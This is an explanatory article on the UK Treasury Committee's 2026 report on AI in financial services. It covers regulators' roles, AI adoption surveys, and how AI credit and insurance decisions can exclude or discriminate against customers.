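# The UK Treasury Committee's 2026 report on artificial intelligence in financial services

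## What did the committee say, and about whom?

*Artificial intelligence in financial services* is a report by the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines the work of HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, and its associated public bodies. The committee released the report on 20 January 2026, when about three-quarters of UK financial firms were using AI. The report mainly examines the authorities that oversee these firms, namely the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and HM Treasury. The committee concluded that all three were taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, and that this exposed consumers and the financial system to "potentially serious harm".

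The committee made three recommendations. By the end of 2026, the FCA should give firms practical guidance on what the consumer protection rules require of them when they use AI, and how well senior managers should understand the AI systems they oversee. The Bank of England and the FCA should run AI-specific stress tests, which assess how firms or markets would fare in a severe but plausible event. The committee set no deadline for these tests. HM Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, a legal status that puts a supplier's services to the financial sector under the regulators' direct oversight.

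The committee used its sharpest language about the designations. More than a year after the regime began, the MPs could not see why the Treasury had been "so slow" to use its powers, according to the passage quoted in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) by Sarah Breeden, the Bank's Deputy Governor for financial stability. The MPs also wanted a committee inside the Bank to press the Treasury if necessary.

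The report has only 24 paragraphs, and most of the harms get a line each. A Reuters story in BusinessWorld, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, lists the main ones: credit decisions that nobody can explain, vulnerable customers shut out by finely tailored products, fraud, and unregulated financial advice from chatbots. The committee also worried about the system as a whole, because of its dependence on a few American technology companies and the risk of trading programs all moving the same way at once. Dame Meg Hillier, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, said she did "not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI incident.

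The committee accepted that AI could bring consumers considerable benefits and did not argue for keeping it out of finance. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) of 15 October that machine learning could help people whom lenders had previously turned away. In the *Oral evidence* of 4 November 2025, Lucy Rigby, the Treasury minister responsible for financial services, recalled a McKinsey report that the insurer Aviva had cut customer complaints by about 65% after it brought AI into claims processing. This example shows the kind of gain the committee had in mind, but it is weak evidence about insurance in general because it is one company's result, relayed by a consultancy and then by a minister keen on adoption.

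### What a select committee can and cannot do

The Commons has a select committee for each government department. UK Parliament's *Select Committees* explains that each committee has up to 11 members, who choose their own subjects, gather written and oral evidence and report to the House. Only backbenchers may serve, so Rigby had to leave the Treasury Committee when she became a minister. Former ministers may serve, and John Glen, a Conservative who questioned her in November, had spent four and a half years as a minister working with the two officials sitting beside her.

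Select committees have limited formal powers. They can send for people, papers and records, but they cannot compel a minister to attend and have no accepted means of punishing anyone who refuses. In practice they rely on goodwill and on the embarrassment a refusal would cause, according to *Select committees*, an explainer by the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how government works. The Treasury Committee wrote that the Treasury "must" designate suppliers and that the Bank and the FCA "must" conduct stress tests, but its report creates no legal duty to do either, and the Treasury faces no penalty if it has not designated any suppliers by the end of 2026.

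The government has undertaken to reply to committee reports within two months where possible, though the Institute for Government notes that it often takes longer. Bodies outside government, such as the Bank of England, send their own replies, and a committee may publish all the replies together. The committee can also call the same people back. Committee chairs usually try to get every member to support a report, because ministers find it harder to dismiss criticism that MPs from their own party have backed. This matters here because Labour MPs were criticising a Labour government's Treasury.

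### The three authorities

The FCA is the regulator responsible for consumer protection, market integrity and competition. It makes and enforces rules for firms. David Geale, its executive director for payments and digital finance, told the Treasury Committee that he could never be confident that all the firms it regulates fully understood AI, because there are around 50,000 of them.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and similar institutions. It dates from the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis. The Bank of England's *What is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)?* puts the number of institutions the PRA supervises at about 1,300, while the FCA puts it at around 1,500. By either count, it supervises far fewer firms than the FCA, but they include those whose failure would do the most damage.

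The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for risks to the whole financial system rather than to individual firms, and it can direct or advise the other authorities. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, who heads the Treasury, sets its remit, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, told the Treasury Committee that such risks could build up in institutions too important to fail, in critical markets such as the one for government bonds, and in services such as payments. He said that in October 2025 the FPC saw no such risk from the AI that firms had already adopted, and had therefore made no recommendations.

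Suppose, for example, that a bank lets an AI model decide who gets a loan. The FCA would consider whether the model treats applicants fairly and whether the bank can explain rejections to them. The PRA would consider whether the model might underestimate losses badly enough to endanger the bank. The FPC would be concerned if a dozen lenders had bought the same model and all stopped lending to the same kind of business in the same week.

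HM Treasury is responsible for the legislation under which the regulators work, sends them letters setting out the government's priorities, and alone can designate a critical third party, but it does not supervise firms. It also wants the industry to grow. Rigby told the Treasury Committee that her core priority was a strategy to make the UK the leading place for financial services by 2035. She said the Chancellor's letters to the regulators had asked them to support the safe adoption of AI as part of the push for growth. Hillier had wondered in October whether this amounted to pressure for light-touch regulation. The FCA's witnesses said it did not, and Hall said that his mandate had not changed, but these denials are weak evidence because serving regulators were unlikely to say anything else in public.

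The UK did not impose AI-specific regulation on financial firms at the time of the report, as the law firm Linklaters observed in *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*. The government had promised a consultation on AI legislation, to be led by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but in November 2025 Rigby could not tell the Treasury Committee when it would begin. The authorities call their approach "technology-agnostic", meaning that a firm has the same obligations whether it uses a person, a spreadsheet or a neural network to do the work.

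That approach relies mainly on two sets of existing rules, and the committee called for guidance on both. The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (the Senior Managers Regime) makes named executives personally accountable for their areas of a firm. For an AI system, the accountable person might be the chief executive, the chief risk officer or the head of a business unit, depending on where the firm uses it. Geale told the Treasury Committee that an executive could not plead ignorance of how the system worked.

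### The inquiry

The committee opened its inquiry on 3 February 2025 with a call for evidence. According to Introducer Today's *MPs to probe Artificial Intelligence across financial services* (2025), it wanted to know how financial services could use AI while protecting consumers. It settled on the question of whether the regulators were doing enough about the risks. The committee received 84 written submissions and held four oral sessions, in which members asked 280 numbered questions.

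The committee heard first from trade associations, on 7 May. In the *Oral evidence* of that day, Hillier called the session the committee's "first foray" into the subject. The witnesses were Jana Mackintosh of UK Finance, which represents banks and payment companies, David Otudeko of the Association of British Insurers, and Amandeep Luther of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, whose members are large banks. Mackintosh was optimistic and cited estimates of productivity gains of up to 30%, without saying whose they were. Glen was less optimistic, and suggested that a firm that can profile its customers closely will be tempted to screen out the expensive ones without anyone noticing. Mackintosh answered that most of the risks were not new, though AI could amplify them, and that a new tool should not change a firm's culture. Glen agreed that it should not, but said it clearly could.

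Three academics followed on 24 June, as the *Oral evidence* for that session records: Sandra Wachter of Oxford, who works on technology and regulation; Galina Andreeva of Edinburgh, who directs a centre for research on credit; and Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge. Wachter said that not even the people who build these systems fully know what goes on inside them. In October, the Labour MP John Grady asked each of the regulators' witnesses whether they agreed. Hall answered that nobody understands the models completely, and that the understanding a firm needs depends on what it stands to lose. For example, a research assistant is a much smaller risk than a trading agent.

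The committee wrote to AI providers on 17 September 2025 and published their replies on 9 October, according to its inquiry page, *AI in financial services* (2025). Six AI and cloud companies replied, including Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. Later that month, an outage at Amazon Web Services stopped some customers from reaching their bank. Hillier wrote to Rigby on 20 October, and the committee soon asked why the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

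The regulators had already given evidence on 15 October, when Rusu and Geale appeared for the FCA alongside Hall and Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank. Hillier asked whether they knew what they were looking for, or were "waiting for something to go wrong before you act". Geale replied that his supervisors look at what a firm designed a product to do, what controls it has and what happens to its customers. They are not coders and do not inspect individual models. Mutton said no approach could get errors down to zero, so as well as working on prevention and detection, the Bank had to make sure that firms could respond and recover when something failed. Chris Coghlan, a Liberal Democrat, said the regulators' evidence gave him "a slight sense of déjà vu". He had audited the models behind complex mortgage investments in New York in 2007, a year before that market collapsed, and said he had not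 understood them and doubted that many people at the bank had either.

The exchange closest to the committee's eventual verdict came in the last session, on 4 November. Grady asked Rigby whether she agreed that the Bank and the FCA were monitoring AI for now and would step in if something went wrong. "Yes, we do," she said, adding that it was right to be alert to the risks and that adopting AI too slowly was also a risk. Her answer is fairly good evidence of what the Treasury wanted from the two bodies. It is weaker evidence of their conduct than it first looks, because the description was Grady's and Rigby runs neither body.

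Hillier sent further questions the same day, and Rigby replied on 13 November. Across the four sessions, the committee had heard from trade bodies, academics, regulators and the Treasury. No consumer organisation, AI company or individual bank appeared in person. As a result, a report so concerned with harm to customers depends a good deal on written submissions.

Nine Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members were present when the committee agreed the report on 14 January 2026. The committee published it at 00:01 on 20 January, but the printed copy is dated 22 January, so some references give the later date. The replies took more than two months, and the committee published them together on 16 April. Financial Institutions News reported in *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026) that all three authorities rejected the "wait and see" label. Parliament's records list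 the inquiry as ending on 30 April 2026, eight months before the two deadlines the committee had set.

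## How much do UK financial firms use AI?

The committee wrote that "some 75%" of UK financial services firms were using AI. Summaries of its report often gave the figure as "more than 75%", including those by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) and the trade magazine MoneyAge, in *Treasury Committee warns current approach to AI risks ‘serious harm’*. Both versions come from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, where the figure is 75%. It was 14 months old when the committee used it, and it covered 118 firms, while the FCA regulates around 50,000.

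### The 2024 survey

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports survey answers from 118 firms. Three-quarters said they were using AI, and another 10% planned to start within three years. Of the 118 firms, 50 were UK banks and building societies, 19 were insurers and 18 were international banks. The rest included lenders, investment firms, payment companies and exchanges.

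Insurers reported the most use, at 95%, just ahead of international banks at 94%. The group that contains exchanges and payment companies reported the least, at 57%. These sector figures are fragile, since the 95% for insurers represents 18 firms out of 19. Among the 81 firms that were neither insurers nor international banks, about two-thirds used AI, so the overall figure depends a good deal on which firms replied.

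The answer also depends on what counts as AI. The regulators defined it as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, in tasks such as learning, decision-making and problem solving. This definition is so broad that some firms listed generalised linear models, statistical formulas that insurers have used to set prices for decades. In 2024, firms still used AI mostly to make predictions from tables of data. The most common technique, at 32% of all use cases (individual applications of AI to one job), was gradient boosting, which makes a prediction by adding up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, accounted for only 17%.

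A firm counted as an AI user if it had at least one use case. The median number of use cases was nine, but it was 39 among large UK banks and 49 among large international banks.

The Bank compared its 75% with 58% two years earlier, but some of the rise may come from a wider question. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) asked about machine learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns patterns from data. The FCA and the Bank sent the first survey in the series to almost 300 firms in 2019 and received 106 responses. About two-thirds of those firms were already using machine learning, according to Connolly's *Bank of England finds two-thirds of industry using machine learning*, and the organisers acknowledged that the sample was unlikely to be representative. A fall from two-thirds in 2019 to 58% in 2022 is hard to believe. It is much more likely that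 different firms replied, or that they read the question differently.

### Why a government survey found only 21%

In early 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses across the economy. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* puts AI use in finance and real estate at 21%, against 16% for all businesses. DSIT also defined AI broadly, so the definition does not explain the gap.

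Much of the gap probably comes from business size. DSIT's survey covered businesses with at least five staff, and 331 of the 407 it reached in finance and real estate had fewer than 50. DSIT then weighted the answers to match the actual mix of businesses, most of which are small. After weighting, businesses with 250 or more staff made up less than 2% of the whole sample. Across all sectors, 36% of those large businesses used AI, compared with 14% of businesses with five to nine staff. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* presents the 21% and the 75% together and also points to larger firms adopting AI first.

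Size cannot be the whole explanation, because 36% is less than half of 75%. DSIT's category also included property businesses such as estate agents, which the Bank and the FCA do not survey. The two surveys may also have attracted different kinds of respondent. When DSIT tested its questionnaire, some businesses without AI felt that a survey about AI was not relevant to them, so the interviewers stopped mentioning AI in their introduction. The Bank and the FCA put AI in the title of their survey, so firms without AI may well not have replied. That would push up the Bank and FCA figure, though nobody has measured by how much.

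Both figures can be right. If a sector had five large banks, all using AI, and 95 small brokers, 19 of them using AI, the adoption rate would be 24%, yet nearly every customer might bank with a firm that uses AI. The regulators' figure is more useful to the committee because harm to consumers depends on how many people deal with firms that use AI, not on how many such firms exist. But that figure does not mean that three-quarters of the firms the FCA regulates were using AI.

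The government repeated its survey between 7 January and 21 April 2026, with 3,503 interviews, and found that the share of all businesses using AI had doubled to 32% (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026). *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports 45% for real estate and 39% for finance, the latter from an analysis by the lettings company Dwelly. The earlier figure of 21% covered both sectors together. It has no exact equivalent for 2026, but a combined figure would fall between 39% and 45%, and on that basis use across the two sectors had roughly doubled as well.

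### The October 2026 survey

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) gives the most recent picture of AI use in the sector. It reports the fourth survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published on 26 October 2026, nine months after the committee's report. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded but only 105 completed the full questionnaire, so some figures are based on 196 firms and others on 105.

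In the wider survey, 86% of firms were using AI. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports the same figure. The regulators warned against comparing the 86% directly with the earlier figures of 75% and 58%, because the respondents and the scope had changed. Some increase is still plausible, because the government's survey also shows one despite using quite different methods.

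The full questionnaire covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as making a payment, with limited human direction. Of the 105 firms that completed it, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. Agents supported decisions that people make at 80% of firms. They could carry out actions within preset rules at 46%, and had what the regulators call conditional autonomy, where a person must approve certain actions, at 22%. Only 2% of firms, about two of the 105, had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement. Even if the 105 firms were a random sample, a count of two would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%.

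Firms were most reluctant to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. No more than 9% expected to do so, even counting plans for the coming year. The large trading firms JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater are similarly cautious and do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times story of 13 November that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

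These numbers offer limited reassurance because they cover only agents. Conventional models that aren't classed as agents can also approve or refuse loan applications, and in the 2024 survey 55% of use cases already involved some automated decision-making. Fully autonomous decisions accounted for 2% of use cases that year. The 2% figure for 2026 is a share of firms, not use cases, so comparing the two doesn't show whether anything has changed.

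Firms' plans are also a poor guide to how far adoption will go. In 2024, 85% of respondents either used AI already or planned to adopt it within three years. In the 2026 survey, more than 85% already used it, about a year earlier than those plans implied, though the survey covered a different set of firms.

### What firms use it for

Most of the activity is in the back office. In 2024, 41% of respondents used AI to improve internal processes, 37% for cybersecurity and 33% to detect fraud. Operations and IT was the largest business area that year, with about 22% of use cases, and had around 31% of AI systems in 2026. The technology has changed more than where firms use it. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images and mostly runs on foundation models, made up 56% of the systems that firms reported in 2026. The 2024 figure for foundation models was 17%. The two categories are not quite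 the same, but the difference is probably too large for definitions alone to explain. The most common agents were for office productivity and writing code.

Customers encounter AI less often, at least knowingly. In 2026, 16% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire used AI agents for automated communications with customers, or 34% including planned deployments. Other systems affect customers without communicating with them. The Stack's report on the 2022 survey listed credit underwriting and insurance pricing among the most advanced uses of machine learning, along with claims handling, identity checks, payment authorisation and trading.

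In credit underwriting, a model typically uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate the chance of default. The lender then applies its own rules to that estimate to approve the application, refuse it or refer it to a member of staff. In claims handling, a model may pass simple claims for quick payment and flag suspicious ones for an investigator. Customers who are refused credit or have a claim investigated might never know that a model was involved.

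In 2024, firms rated 62% of their AI use cases as low in materiality, meaning that the application mattered little to the business, and 16% as high. High-materiality cases were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking. So although back-office tools are the most common, many of the applications that firms consider most important are in businesses that deal directly with the public.

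### What firms can and cannot report

Breeden told the committee that the survey gives the Bank "crucial ongoing insight" into AI use. It gives the regulators a decent idea of which kinds of firm use AI, what they use it for, and where they are holding back. One weakness is that firms choose whether to take part, and the Bank and the FCA presented the 2026 results as evidence about the participating firms only.

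Finastra, which sells software to banks, found in 2026 that 99% of UK financial firms used AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’*. Estimates for the same sector in the same year are therefore 39%, 86% and 99%, so the answer depends heavily on who is asking and whom they ask. Finastra's figure deserves the least weight, since the company benefits if banks believe that all their competitors have already adopted AI.

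A high adoption rate also doesn't show that firms rely heavily on AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives across all industries in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

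Firms may also not know enough about their own AI use to answer accurately. DSIT said that its interviews could not detect "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without their employer's knowledge, and a regulator's questionnaire to the firm cannot detect it either. AI inside bought-in software is also easy to miss. In 2024, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the AI technologies they had, and 34% claimed complete understanding. Firms mostly attributed their partial understanding to the use of models from outside suppliers. They also have a reason to play down how much autonomy their systems have, because they are reporting to their own supervisor. This may have lowered the 2% figure for broad autonomy, though there is no way to tell from the survey.

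The surveys are least informative about harm, the committee's main concern. In 2024 the regulators asked firms to rate a list of risks from 1 to 5. The ratings show which risks worry managers, such as poor data or a cyberattack, but they don't measure how many customers lost money or were refused a loan they could have repaid. The number of use cases doesn't measure harm either, because a tool that summarises meetings and a model that screens a million loan applications each count as one.

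Measuring harm would require different evidence: decisions broken down by type of customer, complaints that investigators can trace to a particular system, and a comparison of the AI's error rate with that of the staff or software it replaced. Many firms may not have this evidence even for their own use. In 2026, 94% of firms that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and a similar share reported periodic reviews.

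## How can AI decisions on credit and insurance harm customers?

The first two consumer harms in the committee's report are decisions that nobody can explain, and products tailored so finely that the most disadvantaged customers lose access to them. A lender could explain a refusal perfectly and still shut someone out, but it is hard to prove that a system excludes people unfairly when nobody can say how it reaches its decisions.

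### From application to refusal

Suppose a woman applies online for a £5,000 loan. The lender gets her income and rent from the form, her borrowing history from a credit reference agency and perhaps, with her permission, recent transactions from her bank. A model turns this data into a score, here a 12% chance that she will default. This lender charges more as the risk rises and refuses anyone above 10%, so it refuses her and sends her a notice saying that she did not meet its lending criteria. All this might take a few seconds, and possibly no employee looks at the application.

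Andreeva told the Treasury Committee that financial institutions had used predictive AI for decades, and that independent teams inside lenders already checked credit models thoroughly. Models now use more data and combine it differently. A traditional scorecard adds and subtracts points, so staff can see which entries lowered an applicant's score most. With gradient boosting, the technique that firms used most in 2024, the effect of one entry depends on the others. A short job history might not affect the score of an applicant with savings but greatly lower the score of one without. The 12% still comes from a calculation, but no single step in it gives a reason that staff could put in a letter.

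Staff may also not know the reason for a decision when their firm bought the AI tool from another company. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) is the professional body for people who calculate insurance and pension risks. In its written evidence, *Treasury Committee: AI in Financial Services* (2025), it warned that firms buying AI tools may not fully understand the data and settings behind them. Staff at such a lender might see only the 12%.

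A lender that knows the reason for a decision may still prefer not to give it. Andreeva cautioned that making insurers disclose exactly what information they use could expose commercially sensitive models and help people game them. That is a fair objection to publishing a whole model, but a much weaker one to telling a customer what counted against her.

Wachter has proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to explain a decision without examining the model's inner workings. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that it refused her because she earns £40,000, and that it would have approved her at £50,000. The lender can find this out by rerunning the model with slightly different entries until the answer changes. Rachel Blake, a Labour member of the committee, noted that Google, IBM, Accenture and Microsoft had adopted the method. She asked what was stopping other organisations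 from doing so, and Wachter said she was not sure.

With this method, the lender chooses which change to report, even though several might reverse the same refusal, such as £10,000 more income or £3,000 less credit card debt. An accurate counterfactual can also conceal unfair treatment. Suppose an otherwise identical applicant two streets away would have needed an income of only £42,000. The explanation that the woman needed £50,000 is true, but it does not reveal that her address raised the income she needed by £8,000. The lender could discover this by comparing her case with many others, but she cannot make that comparison.

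### How a proxy gets in

*Mortgage Lenders Beware*, by the barristers' chambers 42BR, explains that the Equality Act 2010 bars lenders from discriminating, directly or indirectly, against people with protected characteristics such as race, sex or disability. Deleting those characteristics from the data does not prevent discrimination, because other data can stand in for them. For example, the IFoA told the committee that postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity, and that height and driving behaviour can be proxies for gender.

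Wachter gave the Treasury Committee what she called a toy example. A model might find that dog owners repay their loans more often. Most London landlords do not allow pets, so a Londoner with a dog is more likely to own a home, and dog ownership becomes a proxy for wealth. Equality law does not protect people without dogs, and no compliance team would think to test whether a model disadvantages them. Wachter also said, without giving figures, that AI had made redlining, the practice of denying services to particular neighbourhoods, more prevalent in finance.

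Her broader argument, that AI learns from past decisions and repeats them, is only partly true of credit scoring. Many credit models predict whether a borrower will repay, not whether a loan officer would have approved the application, which removes some of the officer's prejudice. But the lender only has repayment records for people it accepted, so it has little data on the kinds of people it used to turn away. Repayment also depends on the terms of the loan. If a lender has charged one group more for years, more of that group will have defaulted, and the model will rate them as riskier.

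Canadian car loans provide some evidence of such patterns in the data. A research group examined more than 50,000 of them and found discrimination against women, according to johansen.se's *AI lending will make finance deals even more unfair for women* (2024). The group concluded that AI could make the discrimination worse, even if it took biased sales staff out of the process. That conclusion is a forecast, so it is weaker evidence than the finding about the loans, which itself comes from another country's market.

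### Exclusion without prejudice

A lender can shut people out even if it uses no proxies and makes no mistakes. In an invented example, a lender makes one-year loans of £1,000 to 1,000 people, raises the money at no cost, and recovers nothing from anyone who defaults. If 5% default and the lender cannot tell in advance who will, the other 950 borrowers must repay the full £1 million between them for the lender to break even. That is £1,052.63 each, an interest rate of 5.3%. In general, if a share *p* of borrowers default, the break-even rate is *p* / (1 − *p*).

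The lender then buys a better model, which divides the same people into 800 with a 2% risk of default and 200 with a 17% risk. The total number of defaults is still 50.

| Borrowers | Default rate | Defaults | Break-even interest rate | Interest on £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, pooled | 5% | 50 | 5.3% | £53 |
| 800 at lower risk | 2% | 16 | 2.0% | £20 |
| 200 at higher risk | 17% | 34 | 20.5% | £205 |

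The 800 borrowers save about £32 each, while the other 200 pay nearly four times as much as before. Under the single price, the 800 paid about £25,000 more in total than their own defaults cost, which covered the losses on the 200.

The lender may well refuse to lend to the 200 at all. Higher interest makes a loan harder to repay, so a rate of 20.5% might itself raise the default rate from 17% to 20%, and the lender would then need to charge 25% to break even. Yet 166 of the 200 would have repaid at the old interest rate, so refusal is wrong for most of the group even though the model's prediction for the group as a whole is right.

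A lender would struggle to keep the single price. A competitor with the better model could offer the 800 lower-risk borrowers a loan at 3%, and they would leave. The original lender would then have only the 200 higher-risk borrowers, and would lose about £25,000 on £200,000 of lending at 5.3%. Glen raised the same concern about insurance with the Treasury Committee, suggesting that technology companies with a lot of data could undercut insurers by refusing to pool risk.

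Suppose 200 of the 1,000 borrowers belong to an ethnic minority, and the higher-risk group contains 80 of them and 120 of the other 800. If the lender refuses the whole group, it turns away 40% of minority applicants and 15% of everyone else, even though its forecasts were accurate and it never had data on ethnicity.

The percentages alone do not establish that this is unlawful. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, criticise research on algorithmic fairness for relying too narrowly on unequal predictions or outcomes as evidence of discrimination. UK law allows a practice that disadvantages a protected group if it is a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. Avoiding bad loans is presumably a legitimate aim, so the argument in court would be about proportionality, for example whether the lender could have predicted defaults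 nearly as well with data that disadvantaged the minority less.

There is also no agreed definition of a fair result. Andreeva told the committee that accepting equal proportions of men and women is one measure of fairness and that there are 20 others. Some measures conflict, such as equal refusal rates across groups and equal treatment of people with the same risk. To refuse 15% of both groups in the example, the lender would have to accept some minority applicants with a 17% risk of default while turning away other people with the same risk.

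Wachter recommended that the committee consider a test called conditional demographic disparity, which Amazon and IBM have built into their tools. It compares the people a lender refuses with the people it accepts. In one example, minority applicants are 40% of the refusals and 15% of the acceptances. The test then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as income. If the gap disappears, income accounts for it; otherwise, other factors are contributing. The result depends heavily on which factor the tester picks. If the model had been using postcode as a proxy for ethnicity, comparing only people from the same postcode would also make the gap disappear.

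Wachter said a Dutch campaign group had recently used the test to uncover systemic discrimination in student financial aid, and that the education minister had apologised. She wants bias testing to be compulsory, with guidance on which test to use. Two-thirds of the common tests her team had examined did not comply with UK and European equality law, mainly because their designers were working in the United States, where the law is different.

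### Why there is so little UK evidence

A lender can run such a test only if it knows which customers belong to which group. Andreeva told the Treasury Committee that banks became so afraid of discrimination claims that they stopped collecting this information, and now have only age and gender. She also said equality law prevents lenders from using protected characteristics even for monitoring. This seems too strict a reading, because counting refusals by ethnicity afterwards does not treat anyone worse, and Wachter would be unlikely to have called for compulsory testing if the law forbade it. But Andreeva had heard from people in the industry that bankers would not dare to ask customers about these characteristics even if they were allowed to. She suggested a shared "golden sample" of people whose characteristics are known, on which lenders could test their models. The IFoA likewise said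 that correcting bias often requires data on protected characteristics that firms may not hold.

There is little direct evidence of harm. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA on behalf of consumers, looked at whether firms' use of personal data harms people with protected characteristics. Financial Institutions News reports that the panel found most experts assume it does, because postcode and credit history overlap with those characteristics and because some groups already have trouble getting financial products. The panel also found that opaque systems make it hard to show that an algorithm is the cause. The experts' assumption deserves some weight, but a regulator cannot use it to identify which lender to investigate or to work out how many customers have lost out.

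In *The double-edged sword of Big Data and AI for the disadvantaged*, Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos (2025) use data from Open Banking, the system that lets customers share their bank transactions with other firms. They asked what would happen if someone wanted to target financially vulnerable people, and found that machine learning was the best way to predict who those people were. They also examined how vulnerability relates to protected characteristics, and what this means for a person's chances of getting credit. A bank could use the same data to identify a vulnerable customer and offer help early, avoid them, or sell them something expensive.

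### Why insurance is different

Lenders would rather know exactly who will default, but insurance depends on not knowing exactly who will suffer a loss. In the same invented population, now treated as 1,000 households, 50 will each suffer a £1,000 loss. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it charges each household £50, ignoring costs. With the better model, it charges 800 households £20 and the other 200 £170. With a perfect model, it would charge 50 households £1,000, the full amount of their loss, and the rest nothing, so it would no longer be providing insurance.

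Wachter told the Treasury Committee that insurance is a bet that becomes unfair when the insurer knows everything about a customer who knows nothing about the insurer. She was particularly worried about unconventional data, such as workout records from a health app. Although people now know that postcodes can reveal ethnicity, nobody is sure what workout records reveal.

The IFoA said that more accurate risk assessment can lower premiums for people with a lower risk and make cover unaffordable for people with a higher one. It called the right amount of pooling "a key societal question" and did not try to answer it. This admission carries weight because the IFoA's members do much of the work of pricing insurance. Its reassurance that insurers have been managing bias for decades carries less weight because it offered no evidence.

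The case for precise pricing is strongest where customers can change their behaviour. Lawrence pointed out that young people who drive carefully get better deals if they let a device in the car monitor them. The monitoring may also prevent some accidents. The same argument does not apply to an inherited illness, which customers cannot change. Exclusion from insurance also harms people differently from exclusion from lending. Someone who cannot get a loan may at least avoid a debt they could not repay, but someone who cannot get insurance still has to bear the whole risk themselves.

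Glen asked whether insurers might become so confident in their data that they stopped serving some groups. Andreeva agreed this was a danger. She thought the Consumer Duty offered some protection, but accepted that some groups of customers were still underserved.

### When better data let people in

New data can also help some applicants in the loan example. Suppose the lender already refuses the 200 higher-risk applicants, then obtains data that divides them into 100 people with a 4% risk of default and 100 with a 30% risk. There are still 34 defaults in all. The first 100 can now borrow at 4.2%, and the other 100 are no worse off, since they already could not get a loan.

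Lenders have been sorting applicants for decades, so AI is probably replacing cruder sorting in most cases, rather than a single price for everyone. Lenders also refuse some applicants because they have too little information about them, not because of anything bad in their records. A recent immigrant may have repaid every debt for 20 years but have no UK credit history. Andreeva told the committee that exploring other kinds of data was "the way to go" for people like this, and that experiments were under way.

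Senyo (2025), a professor of financial technology at the University of Southampton, made a similar case to the committee in *A Response to AI in Financial Services Inquiry*. Senyo suggested that mobile phone and social media data could help extend banking and credit to people who have neither. But phone records collected for this purpose could reveal someone's daily movements. Many older and poorer people also lack the smartphone or skills that these services require, so people with the least credit history may also have the least data of this kind. Senyo wanted the government to require explainable systems for critical financial decisions, regular bias audits, and human support for vulnerable customers.

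Neither Senyo nor the IFoA gave figures showing how approvals or premiums changed after a UK firm adopted AI. Wachter and Andreeva gave none either when they appeared in June. The mechanisms on both sides are sound, and both probably operate somewhere, but without such figures nobody can say which has the larger effect.

### What a refused customer can demand

People refused credit or insurance by an automated system have some rights under data protection law, and Parliament recently changed them. Previously, firms could not make fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, except in a few narrow circumstances. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this general ban with a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, two weeks after the committee's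 report, and does not apply to earlier decisions.

The new rules cover a decision if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and no human was meaningfully involved in making it, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Tighter conditions apply to especially sensitive data, such as health records, so a life insurer that uses them has less freedom to automate decisions than a lender that looks only at income and debts.

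As safeguards, a firm that makes such a decision must give the customer information about it and let her put her side of the case, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. The information must concern her own case, so a firm cannot just repeat its privacy notice. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* quotes the draft guidance as requiring enough information for people to "meaningfully understand the decision" and the aspects of their case that influenced it. On this reading, the letter about "lending criteria" at the start of this section would fall short of the requirement, and a counterfactual explanation would come much closer to meeting it.

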